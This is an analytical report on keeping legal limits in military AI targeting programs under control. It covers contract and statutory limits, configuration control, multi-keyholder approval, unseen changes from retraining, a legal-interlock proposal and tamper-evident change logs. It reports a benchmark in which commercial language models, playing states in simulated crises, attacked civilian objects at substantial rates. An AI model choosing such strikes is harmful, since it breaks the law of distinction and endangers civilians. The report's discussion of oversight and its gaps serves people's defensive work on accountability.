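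The clinic is a harder case for the designers, because here the fixed list leaves people less safe. They could fix only part of the rule, building in the filter for protected places so that nobody can switch it off while letting the staff edit the list. The staff could then add the clinic in minutes, but they could also delete every entry, which would have the same effect as switching the filter off.

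### OpenAI's attempt to freeze the law by contract

OpenAI claims to have fixed legal limits through a contract. In late February 2026 it agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for classified work, and it published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). According to OpenAI, the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if those laws and policies later change.

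The published wording is much less clear. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". It forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither passage gives a date for the law or policy it refers to. A third passage cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but only to require rigorous testing of AI in such weapons before deployment.

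On X, a user asked Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of the action. She replied that OpenAI had intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". OpenAI's chief strategy officer made a similar statement, according to Astral Codex Ten. But a court would look mainly at the contract's words and what both sides understood by them, and Mulligan spoke only for OpenAI.

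Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an article from the research company Answer.AI, that the published wording does not have the effect Mulligan intended. Their main authority is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, regulators promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey new laws as they took effect. Howard and Versweyveld add that lawyers already use freezing clauses, mainly in international investment agreements, to state that only the laws in force at signing apply. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant that.

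That is a convincing reading of the published terms. OpenAI's best counter-argument is the date attached to the directive. Howard and Versweyveld treat the sentence containing that date as only a description of Pentagon policy, but courts usually try to give every term some effect. Even if a court did so here, the date would freeze only the testing requirement. Astral Codex Ten adds that a frozen directive would contradict "all lawful purposes" as soon as the Pentagon adopted a looser directive.

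Howard and Versweyveld are less persuasive when they doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would work. They cite a case in which a railway gave an injured couple free passes for life in 1871, Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court then refused to enforce the deal. That decision stops people from contracting for something Congress has forbidden, but a Pentagon promise to do less than the law allows would take no power away from Congress. The savings banks in *Winstar* won their case because the regulators had promised to bear the risk of a change in the law. An explicit clause might therefore entitle OpenAI to damages, or at least to end the contract, though neither remedy would undo a strike.

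A freezing clause would not prevent reinterpretation anyway, because reinterpretation doesn't change the text that the clause freezes. Suppose the supplier's contract for the targeting program applied only the law in force at signing, and OLC later concluded that the smugglers were enemy fighters. The government would say that they had been lawful targets at signing too, and the program would recommend 84 vehicles as targets. The Pentagon could also reinterpret the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the government already calls flexible.

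A contractual limit is more durable if it describes the forbidden conduct. OpenAI came closer to this on 2 March, when it announced new terms on surveillance. The Pentagon now accepts that the contract prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons", including with personal data that the Pentagon has bought. The published terms on weapons, however, prohibit autonomous use only where some other rule requires human control, although OpenAI describes its red line as a ban on directing autonomous weapons at all. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called most of the published language "window dressing" on a licence for all lawful use, and Brad Carson, a former General Counsel of the Army, agreed. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards that it controls, which would matter more than the contract if they block some lawful uses.

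### Putting limits in a statute

An agency that writes its own limits can also waive them. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the department's list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and cannot waive statutes, regulations or government-wide policy.

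Congress has been considering similar protection for limits on military AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 defence authorisation act that would put rules on autonomous weapons into statute. According to Arms Control Today, the committee mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted their language into its draft. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes some of the text. Its provisions differ in how much they would take out of the Pentagon's hands:

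| Provision | Who could loosen it later |
|---|---|
| No AI or autonomous technology in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Congress |
| No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon lawyers, by reading "appropriate" more loosely |
| Weapons must comply with treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon, by rewriting its policy or the rules of engagement |
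| Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it | Congress, though the Pentagon would judge whether a weapon complies |

Small Wars Journal reported that provisions by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would keep humans involved in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and so effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. That seems optimistic, because the provisions take their phrase about human judgement from the existing directive. The Pentagon could write a looser directive and claim that it still meets the statute.

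The Coons-Reed bill also contains a limit that could lapse without another vote. It would require that operators be able to take manual control of an AI weapon, but only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones, according to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Coons's office. This sensibly avoids writing today's doubts about the technology into permanent law, but it gives whoever measures reliability great influence over when the limit ends. The committee's text assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

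The House committee's bill would set a more changeable limit, because it would leave the Pentagon to write the rules extending the directive to mission planning. The U.S. House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) combines the two methods. Its requirements would apply in addition to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon could add restrictions through its own policy, but only Congress could remove those in the statute.

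None of this is law yet. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed, and staff from the two committees have been negotiating a compromise. In early December, people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until the negotiators publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether the Senate's limits on autonomous weapons have survived.

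The defence bill and the stand-alone bills will expire if Congress does not enact them by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, so they would write the replacement defence bill, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. His limits might then return in a stricter form. But Trump could veto the new bill, whereas this year's limits are part of a package that his own party needs to pass.

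### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A middle design makes limits easy to tighten and hard to loosen, as American rules of engagement already do for lower commanders. To use it in software, engineers need an exact test of which changes are which. One way is to list every attack that the program could recommend, in every situation it might meet. Call this set P(old) before the change and P(new) after it. The change is a tightening if

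P(new) ⊆ P(old),

which means that the program can recommend nothing it could not recommend before. Any other change is a loosening, even if it also removes permissions. Raising the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.97 is a tightening. So is adding a clinic to the protected list, while adding the smugglers to the list of enemy forces is a loosening.

Like a reporting duty based on effects, this test catches changes that leave the settings file untouched. It is also better than counting recommendations, which can miss a loosening. Suppose a closed clinic still protects two of the armed group's trucks, and a new clinic opens beside three others. If a technician replaces the old address with the new one, the number of recommendations falls from 34 to 33, but two of the 33 are new, so the edit is a loosening. The technician could instead make the change in two steps. Adding the new clinic would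 take effect at once and leave 31 recommendations. The closed clinic would keep its protection, and the two trucks would stay off the list, until someone with authority agreed to remove it.

Other cases are harder to repair:

- **Protecting one group can expose another.** The armed group shells a village from beside a mosque. Adding the mosque to the protected list spares the worshippers and leaves the villagers under fire. The test still calls this a tightening, because it counts the attacks that the program may recommend and ignores the people who die when it recommends none.
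- **Removing one target can promote another.** If the staff have time to review only the 30 trucks with the highest certainty scores, four of the 34 never reach them. Protecting a clinic beside three of the top 30 brings three of those four into view. The program's permissions have shrunk, but the people in those three trucks are in more danger.
- **Nobody can list everything a trained model would do.** Engineers can only test samples. If they run 1,000 realistic vehicles through a retrained model and find none that is newly eligible for attack, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Among 10,000 vehicles, that could mean 30 new targets. Finding even one makes the update a loosening, so almost every retraining would probably need full approval.

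The design can also discourage the caution it is meant to allow. For example, a commander raises the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.98 while his troops are near a crowded market, then wants to return to 0.95 the next day. The return counts as a loosening, and if it takes a week to approve, he may not tighten the setting next time. Engineers can avoid this by comparing each change with the last set of permissions that senior officials approved, so that the commander can move freely within that set but never beyond it. However, if the clinic opened after that approval, another officer could delete it from the list without exceeding what the officials had approved. New facts about protected places would therefore have to become part of the approved version as soon as anyone enters them.

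People who favour executive control can object that the design is biased because it makes wrongly sparing a target easy and correcting that mistake hard, and American soldiers may die as a result. The law of armed conflict has a similar bias, since it protects people whose status is in doubt. Still, how long to delay loosening the limits is a policy choice that the mathematics does not settle.

### What would justify fixing a particular rule

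A rule's history is one source of evidence on whether it should be fixed or changeable. If officials have mostly changed the rule by loosening it under pressure, and their successors have mostly reversed those changes, fixing it would have done little harm. OLC's definition of torture fits that description. The Law of War Manual is evidence for keeping rules changeable, because a manual fixed in 2015 would still lack the 2023 presumption that people are civilians in case of doubt.

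Another test is whether lawyers agree on what the rule requires. The Pentagon could ask ten judge advocates to apply the rule to the same 100 cases. If their answers nearly always match, the rule is definite enough to encode. The standard "appropriate levels of human judgment" would probably fail this test.

The Pentagon could also run a fixed rule alongside the working program for a year, logging every recommended attack that the rule would have blocked without actually blocking any. Independent lawyers could then judge how many of those attacks were lawful and necessary. This would measure how often the rule blocks justified attacks better than how well it prevents attempts to stretch the law, since a quiet year contains few such attempts.

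Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to enact a "five-second rule" to ensure meaningful human control of AI weapons. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. But a ship's crew facing an incoming missile may not have five seconds. Measuring how long operators need and how long each kind of weapon allows them would show where Congress could safely fix such a number in law.

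On present evidence, the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest candidate for a fixed limit. Congress can state it in one sentence, a President can make the decision himself even under extreme time pressure, and nobody could undo a mistaken launch. The case is weaker for Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Targeting includes tasks such as reading satellite images, and a ban might remove a useful check on human error in some of them.

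## Approving changes to legal settings in weapons software

Few legal limits are as safe for Congress to make permanent as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Armed forces will have to keep changing the lists and thresholds in a targeting program, so somebody must decide who has to approve a change and how the program can verify that approval. Engineers have worked on both problems for decades, mostly to prevent accidents, theft and sabotage. Their methods are good at stopping a careless technician or an intruder, but much weaker against a government that has decided the law now permits more.

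### From a request to an installed setting

Configuration control is the engineering discipline of approving, identifying and recording every change to a fielded system. Under it, adding the smugglers to the hypothetical program's list of enemy forces would take seven steps:

| Step | What happens in the smugglers' case | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An officer asks in writing to add one named network and attaches the President's declaration | A name that nobody with authority asked for |
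| Legal review | A judge advocate compares the entry with the declaration and the OLC opinion | An entry that covers the whole network when the opinion covers only its armed members |
| Testing | Engineers run the old and new settings on the same 100 vehicles and list the 50 new recommendations | Side effects, such as trucks from a farm cooperative with a similar name |
| Approval | People who did not write the change accept or refuse it | Haste or pressure at the earlier steps |
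| Signing | The approvers use secret keys to attach a digital signature to the file | Edits made after approval |
| Delivery | A network or a courier carries the file to each unit | Units working from different rules |
| Verification on the device | The program checks the signature and version before it loads the file | Forged, damaged or outdated files |

A digital signature is a number that software calculates from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. The program must also check the version number, because an old file's signature remains valid. Otherwise, if the President took the smugglers off the list, someone could put them back by reinstalling the old file.

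A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are right. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which carried a genuine signature. Approvers should therefore sign only the exact file that the engineers tested.

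Companies also tend to test settings less thoroughly than code. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty configuration file that had gone through lighter checks than its software releases. Adding a name to a list of enemy forces looks as harmless as updating a configuration file.

Slow procedures can also lead to deaths. In February 1991 the US Army corrected a timing error in the software of its Patriot missile defences. The correction reached the battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 26 February, a day after the battery failed to track an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers there.

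In a weapons program, a configuration control board usually handles approval of changes. Its members include engineers, testers, maintenance staff and users. In American practice, the program manager normally chairs the board and makes the decision after hearing the others. The board need not include a lawyer. This works well for technical questions, such as whether a new antenna will interfere with the radar, but naming a new enemy is a legal and political decision, and a program manager's job is to deliver working equipment on time.

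### Two people, coded locks and shared keys

Separation of duties gives different steps to different people. The officer who requests the smugglers' entry can't approve it, and the technician who installs the file can't sign it. AI programming tools complicate this, because if one model both writes and reviews a change, a single misunderstanding of the rule can pass both steps. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer had approved guidance on such tools, in effect since 8 September.

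The two-person rule requires two qualified people for a single act, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. American nuclear forces apply it to handling and launching warheads. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and an immediate launch normally also requires a second crew in another centre.

Permissive action links are coded locks inside nuclear weapons. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied troops would have delivered some of the bombs. A crew can't arm a locked weapon without a code that senior authorities release with the order to use it.

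A lock works only if the people who hold the code want it to. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that the locks would delay a launch in war. The Air Force has denied this. These nuclear controls also do not restrain the President. The officers check that an order is authentic, but no second official has to agree that it is wise or lawful.

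Cryptographers can build a multi-party rule into the signing key itself, using an idea Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, hidden in the curve 7 + 3x + 2x². Five people each receive one point on the curve: 12 at x = 1, 21 at x = 2, 34 at x = 3, 51 at x = 4 and 72 at x = 5. Any three points determine the curve, and the secret is its value at x = 0. The first three people can calculate it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Many curves of this kind pass through any two points, so two people can't tell which is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic, which ensures that two people learn nothing about the secret.

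In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of a secret key to make part of a signature, and software combines any k of the n parts into one that the device accepts. The holders never put the key itself together. A thief who steals one officer's share can't sign anything with it alone. The finished signature usually doesn't reveal which officers took part, so somebody has to record that separately. For legal settings, it may be better to have the device require three ordinary signatures, which take a little more storage but identify the signers.

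### Three keys out of five

Suppose five people hold keys to the program's legal settings, and a loosening change needs three of them. Suppose also that each keyholder would wrongly approve a bad change with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A bad change passes if three, four or five of them get it wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058.

A single approver would let through 20% of bad changes, and this panel lets through about 5.8%. The cost is that three keyholders must be reachable. If each is available with probability 0.9, a lawful and urgent change fails for want of signatures only when at least three are missing:

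10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

That is about 0.9% of the time, against 10% with a single approver. The panel is better on both counts, as long as its members decide for themselves:

| Arrangement | Bad change passes | Lawful urgent change blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 10% |
| 3 of 5, all independent | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5, all independent | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 9, all independent | 2.0% | 0.1% |
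| 3 of 5, two follow the same superior | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 5, three or more follow the same superior | 20% | 0.9% |

The last row assumes that the superior is also wrong 20% of the time. Once three keyholders sign whatever he wants, the other two can't block a change, however careful they are, because three signatures make a quorum. Nine keyholders who all follow one general also let through 20% of bad changes. Even if the nine follow him on only about a fifth of bad proposals and judge the rest independently, they do no better than five people who are always independent. For a force choosing between more keyholders and more independent ones, independence matters more.

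These probabilities are invented, and real errors are rarely independent, even when nobody gives orders. Five people who read the same mistaken intelligence report will probably make the same mistake. The senior officials who reviewed the interrogation opinions in 2002 had this problem, since all their facts came from the CIA. Outages may not be independent either. If the keyholders share one communications link that is down 10% of the time, the panel can't sign anything 10% of the time.

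Keyholders, who vote on changes to the legal settings, should have different superiors and different sources of information, and should record their votes before seeing anyone else's. A commander could hold one key, a judge advocate from another command a second, and a testing official a third. The judge advocate might still hesitate to refuse a change after Hegseth replaced the services' top lawyers in 2025.

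A reinterpretation of the law is the hardest case because it changes the legal standard that all the keyholders are supposed to apply. Once OLC has concluded that the smugglers count as enemy forces, that opinion binds the civilian officials on the panel, and the officers are unlikely to ignore it. The keyholders can still check that the President declared the network hostile and that the technician entered the right name. The panel therefore protects against a mistyped entry or an overeager commander but does little about a bad legal opinion.

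Giving a key to someone the President cannot dismiss would help, but it would also let that person veto the commander-in-chief, which supporters of executive control reject. In a June 2026 memorandum, quoted in WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), President Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A milder design would let the President overrule a refusal in writing and under his own name. He would keep the decision, and nobody could later attribute it to the panel.

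### What Directive 3000.09 requires when a weapon changes

The Pentagon already requires several officials to approve some autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

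All three officials must agree each time, which is stricter than requiring three of five. If each official independently approved 20% of bad weapons, only 0.8% would pass. But all three work under the Secretary of Defense, and the President can remove any of them, so the true figure is probably higher.

An approved weapon needs a new review, again in two rounds, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved version, so that it falls outside the scope of the original approval. Both parts of that test leave room for argument. If the hypothetical program fired by itself and officials had approved it for use against the armed group's vehicles, adding the smugglers would seem to change its targets substantially. But if officials had approved it for use against "vehicles of declared hostile forces", the President's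 declaration would put the smugglers within the existing scope, and the program would not need a new review.

The service or command that owns the weapon decides first whether to submit it for review. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only on request. Its members include representatives of the General Counsel's office, the testing office and the Joint Staff.

Other duties apply even when senior approval is not required. The services must arrange a legal review when they modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and engineers must retest it to confirm that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". Combatant commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption. Officials must also design the hardware and software so that the relevant staff can audit and explain the technology. Scharre (2023), an analyst at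 the Center for a New American Security, noted that this design requirement was new and linked it to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it might not apply to a program that only recommends trucks as targets. Even if officials treated the program as part of a weapon, the weapon would not need senior review, because a person selects each target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Programs of this kind are spreading. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools that would scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

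The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues noted that there was no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had made the update. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version and is probably still in force, although the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change.

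Pentagon leaders have been shortening reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions of 28 September on counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and approvers must use clearances that other services have already given.

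Much of this is sensible, because drone attacks leave little time and duplicate paperwork doesn't make anyone safer. The word "material" creates a risk, though, because someone has to decide whether an updated model with the same product name is a material change before running the tests that would show it. When a second service relies on the first one's documents, its approval also adds little independent judgement.

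### When a model update changes the legal judgement

Every control described so far assumes that the approvers can see the change. In the hypothetical program, retraining made the farm truck a target without changing the settings, so five honest keyholders comparing the old and new settings files would have found no difference to vote on.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, called on the Pentagon to define how senior reviews would handle the retraining of machine-learning models. The revised directive requires a new review when algorithms differ substantially, but doesn't specify whether the same algorithm counts as different after training on new data.

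The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, requires testers to establish when, how and how often a model is trained, and which tests each round of training requires. They must keep a set of test cases that the developers never see, watch for changes in the data the model receives in the field, and support going back to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The manual also warns that training twice on identical data can produce two different models.

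However, the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its writers promised to add procedures once they matured. The manual would cover a program that learned to recognise trucks from labelled pictures, but not a language model that reads reports and proposes targets.

A useful retest would compare individual decisions as well as average accuracy. Suppose engineers run 1,000 recorded vehicles through the old and new models. Each model recommends 340 and makes the same number of mistakes, so a summary shows no change. But the new model recommends 12 vehicles that the old one did not. A judge advocate should examine those 12 one at a time before anyone signs the approval. The signature should cover the model, the written instructions and the settings together, so that replacing any one of them requires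 approving all three again.

The benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) suggests how far legal behaviour can shift when a force changes its model. Drinkall ran 90 simulated international crises in three regions. Three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, played countries in conflict and chose their actions over several turns. He measured how often they chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. He also gave each strike a simulated casualty value, adapted from the estimates military planners use, and recorded the average and the highest.

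All three models attacked civilian objects, which the principle of distinction forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made them look safer than they were.

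If a military replaced the more cautious of these models with the less cautious one, strikes on civilian objects could nearly quadruple without a lawyer changing any rule. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means deciding how much legal and moral risk is acceptable.

The numbers should not be applied to real weapons. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The casualty values come from his own scoring, the crises were fictional, and the companies have since released much newer models. The large gap between suppliers is more useful, and anyone can check whether it persists by running the same crises on newer models. An armed force could also run them before each update, with its own rules of engagement in the instructions.

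The force can retest a model after an update only if it knows about the update. When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model without sending a file for anyone to sign. According to Mondaq, the June memorandum calls for contract clauses ensuring that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on. If the Pentagon had a copy that only it could update, the model would be back under configuration control, but the Pentagon would still have to do the testing.

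### A legal check before each act

People who approve a weapon's settings before installation can't anticipate every situation it will meet. In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed an extra check at the moment of action, as part of what they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Their proposal's defence section draws mainly on Australian policy, which requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each military function that uses AI.

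For a military system, the registry entry would include the state of its model. Planners would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as usual, then pair paragraphs of the plan with exact rules that software can test. A legal officer would review them, and they would take effect once the commander approved them. A separate component, the legal interlock, would apply those rules and could allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. In a drone or other physical system, a dedicated chip would enforce the interlock's decision.

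The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in mountains where it will probably lose radio contact. Four rules are stored on the drone's chip, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them, and other rules stay at headquarters. The plan sets limits in advance, and the drone's authority ends when it reaches them. When contact returns, the drone reports what it did, and headquarters can revoke its mission.

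If someone retrains a registered model without permission, the next identity check should detect that it no longer matches the registered version, and the system can lose some or all of its authority. Commanders can also require several officers to agree before certain kinds of attack, each through a separately run interlock, so that one hacked component can't authorise force. This is a threshold scheme like the one with five keyholders. The paper applies it to attacks, but a military could also use it to approve changes to the rules themselves, where there would be more time to collect signatures.

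The identity check detects that a model has changed, which is much easier than working out what the change does. Once officials register a retrained model, it passes the check even if it now misclassifies farm trucks as enemy trucks. The interlock would catch the error only if one of its exact rules happened to exclude the truck. A rule such as "attack only vehicles of the armed group" would not catch it, because the rule relies on the model to identify whose vehicle it is.

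The paper acknowledges some of this. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgements of distinction and proportionality, and software may only inform those judgements. Each weapon would still need the ordinary legal review. A system out of contact would follow the last rules it received, so it could miss stricter rules that headquarters had ordered an hour earlier. The design records the name of an officer who approves an act without thinking about it, but does not prevent the approval. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

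The architecture remains a proposal. Blycha and colleagues report no field results, and they intend to compare combinations of safeguards in simulations. Nobody will know how often the interlock would stop unlawful or lawful attacks until someone tests the architecture with real staff under time pressure.

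## Records of rule changes and who outside sees them

A registry can name the officer who approved a change, but that helps an investigator only if nobody has edited or deleted the entry since. The Justice Department's ethics office could not get most of John Yoo's emails about the interrogation opinions because they no longer existed. A tamper-evident log is designed to let outsiders detect altered or deleted entries.

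### Detecting an altered entry

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, 32 bytes long for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who kept yesterday's hash of the list of enemy forces can therefore tell whether today's list is identical.

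In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a technician alters the third entry of 100, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. Correcting the fourth creates the same mismatch in the fifth, and so on to the end. A computer can rewrite all 97 later entries in a moment, so the chain alone doesn't stop him. Someone outside his office can detect the change by comparing the end of the new chain with a copy of the final hash made before he altered the record.

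Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to a chain, the operator must supply a hash for almost every later entry, about 34 megabytes. A Merkle tree is much faster to check. Software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth is present, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first pair and one for the last three together. The checker hashes the fourth entry and combines it with the three supplied hashes in order. If the result equals the root hash she already holds, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so in a log of 1,048,576 entries the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640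 bytes with SHA-256, about as much data as 100 words of plain text.

A consistency proof shows that the old entries are unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. Once the log has seven, the operator sends her one hash covering the three new entries. Together, that hash and her saved root must produce the new root, which they can't do if anyone has altered the first four entries. Even for a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

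### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A browser accepts that a site belongs to a bank because a company called a certification authority has issued a certificate for it, and most authorities can issue one for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed that year, records certificates in public logs. The owner of a site can find false certificates in these logs, though logging doesn't prevent an authority from issuing them.

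In September 2015 Google found from the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then a leading certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec admitted to issuing 23 improper test certificates, and Google quickly found more in the logs. By late 2018 Google's Chrome browser no longer trusted certificates from Symantec's old system. The logs provided the evidence, but the correction also depended on a site owner with a reason to check them and a browser maker able to punish Symantec.

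Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018. A targeting program could similarly load a settings file only if it came with proof that the file was in the log. Officials could then not install a new setting without recording it. The program could check the proof without contacting the log, which matters for units with poor communications.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, supplying the weapons with the one that contains the smugglers' entry and the auditors with the one that doesn't, and every proof would pass verification. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, leave the remedy to others and advise users to treat each log as a trusted third party. Browser makers reduce the risk by requiring evidence from logs run by different operators.

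Newer systems add witnesses, independent organisations that each store the last root they saw. When the log grows, the operator sends every witness the new root with a consistency proof, and a witness signs only if the new log extends the old one. If the program accepts a root only with signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If three signatures were enough, the operator could get two conflicting roots accepted with the help of one dishonest witness.

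Because a witness handles only hashes, an allied government, a university or a newspaper could witness a classified log without learning what was in it.

### What a change record should hold

For the smugglers' change in the hypothetical targeting program, a useful entry would look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | "Armed group" becomes "armed group; smuggling network" | Restore the earlier rule exactly |
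| Legal source | The OLC opinion, the President's declaration and the rules of engagement, each with its date and hash | Check whether the entry goes further than the opinion |
| Approvers | The three keyholders who signed, and anyone who refused | Ask the person who refused why |
| Reason | The network carries weapons for the armed group | Compare it with the intelligence available that week |
| Test results | 34 recommendations before, 84 after, with the 50 new ones listed | Look for farm trucks among the 50 |
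| Time | When each person signed and when each unit loaded the file | Match a strike to the rule in force |
| Expiry | 90 days, unless the keyholders renew it | Find permissions that have outlived their facts |

The entry should record refusals because dissent usually stays inside the government. Judge advocates objected to the interrogation reasoning in 2003, but the public did not see their objections until more than two years later. The entry should also include hashes of the model and its written instructions, so that nobody can swap either without leaving a trace.

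A log that records the time and old value of each change also lets auditors find temporary changes. If a commander lowers the certainty required for an attack for a day and then restores it, the log holds two entries, and an auditor can ask what the force attacked in between.

### Committing to a secret change

Much of such an entry would be classified. A cryptographic commitment lets officials lock in the entry's contents now and disclose them later. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message inside, and whoever has the key can later open the box in public to show the original message.

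To commit to an entry, the Pentagon would hash it together with a long random number and put only the hash in the public log. Years later it would release the entry and the random number, and anyone could repeat the calculation to check that the hash matched. If the Pentagon left out the random number, an enemy could easily guess an entry such as a certainty threshold between 0.50 and 0.99 by hashing all 50 possible values and seeing which one matched.

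Officials could commit to each part of the entry separately. They could then publish the legal source and the reason while keeping the threshold secret, and readers could check that the published parts matched the original entry.

Outsiders can learn something about a rule change even while its details stay secret. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) analyses a scheme that stores commitments in a public log along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on hidden values is correct without revealing them. A newspaper or an oversight body can then judge a later complaint. For the targeting program, such a proof could show that a secret edit tightened the rule by raising the required certainty, without revealing the old or new number.

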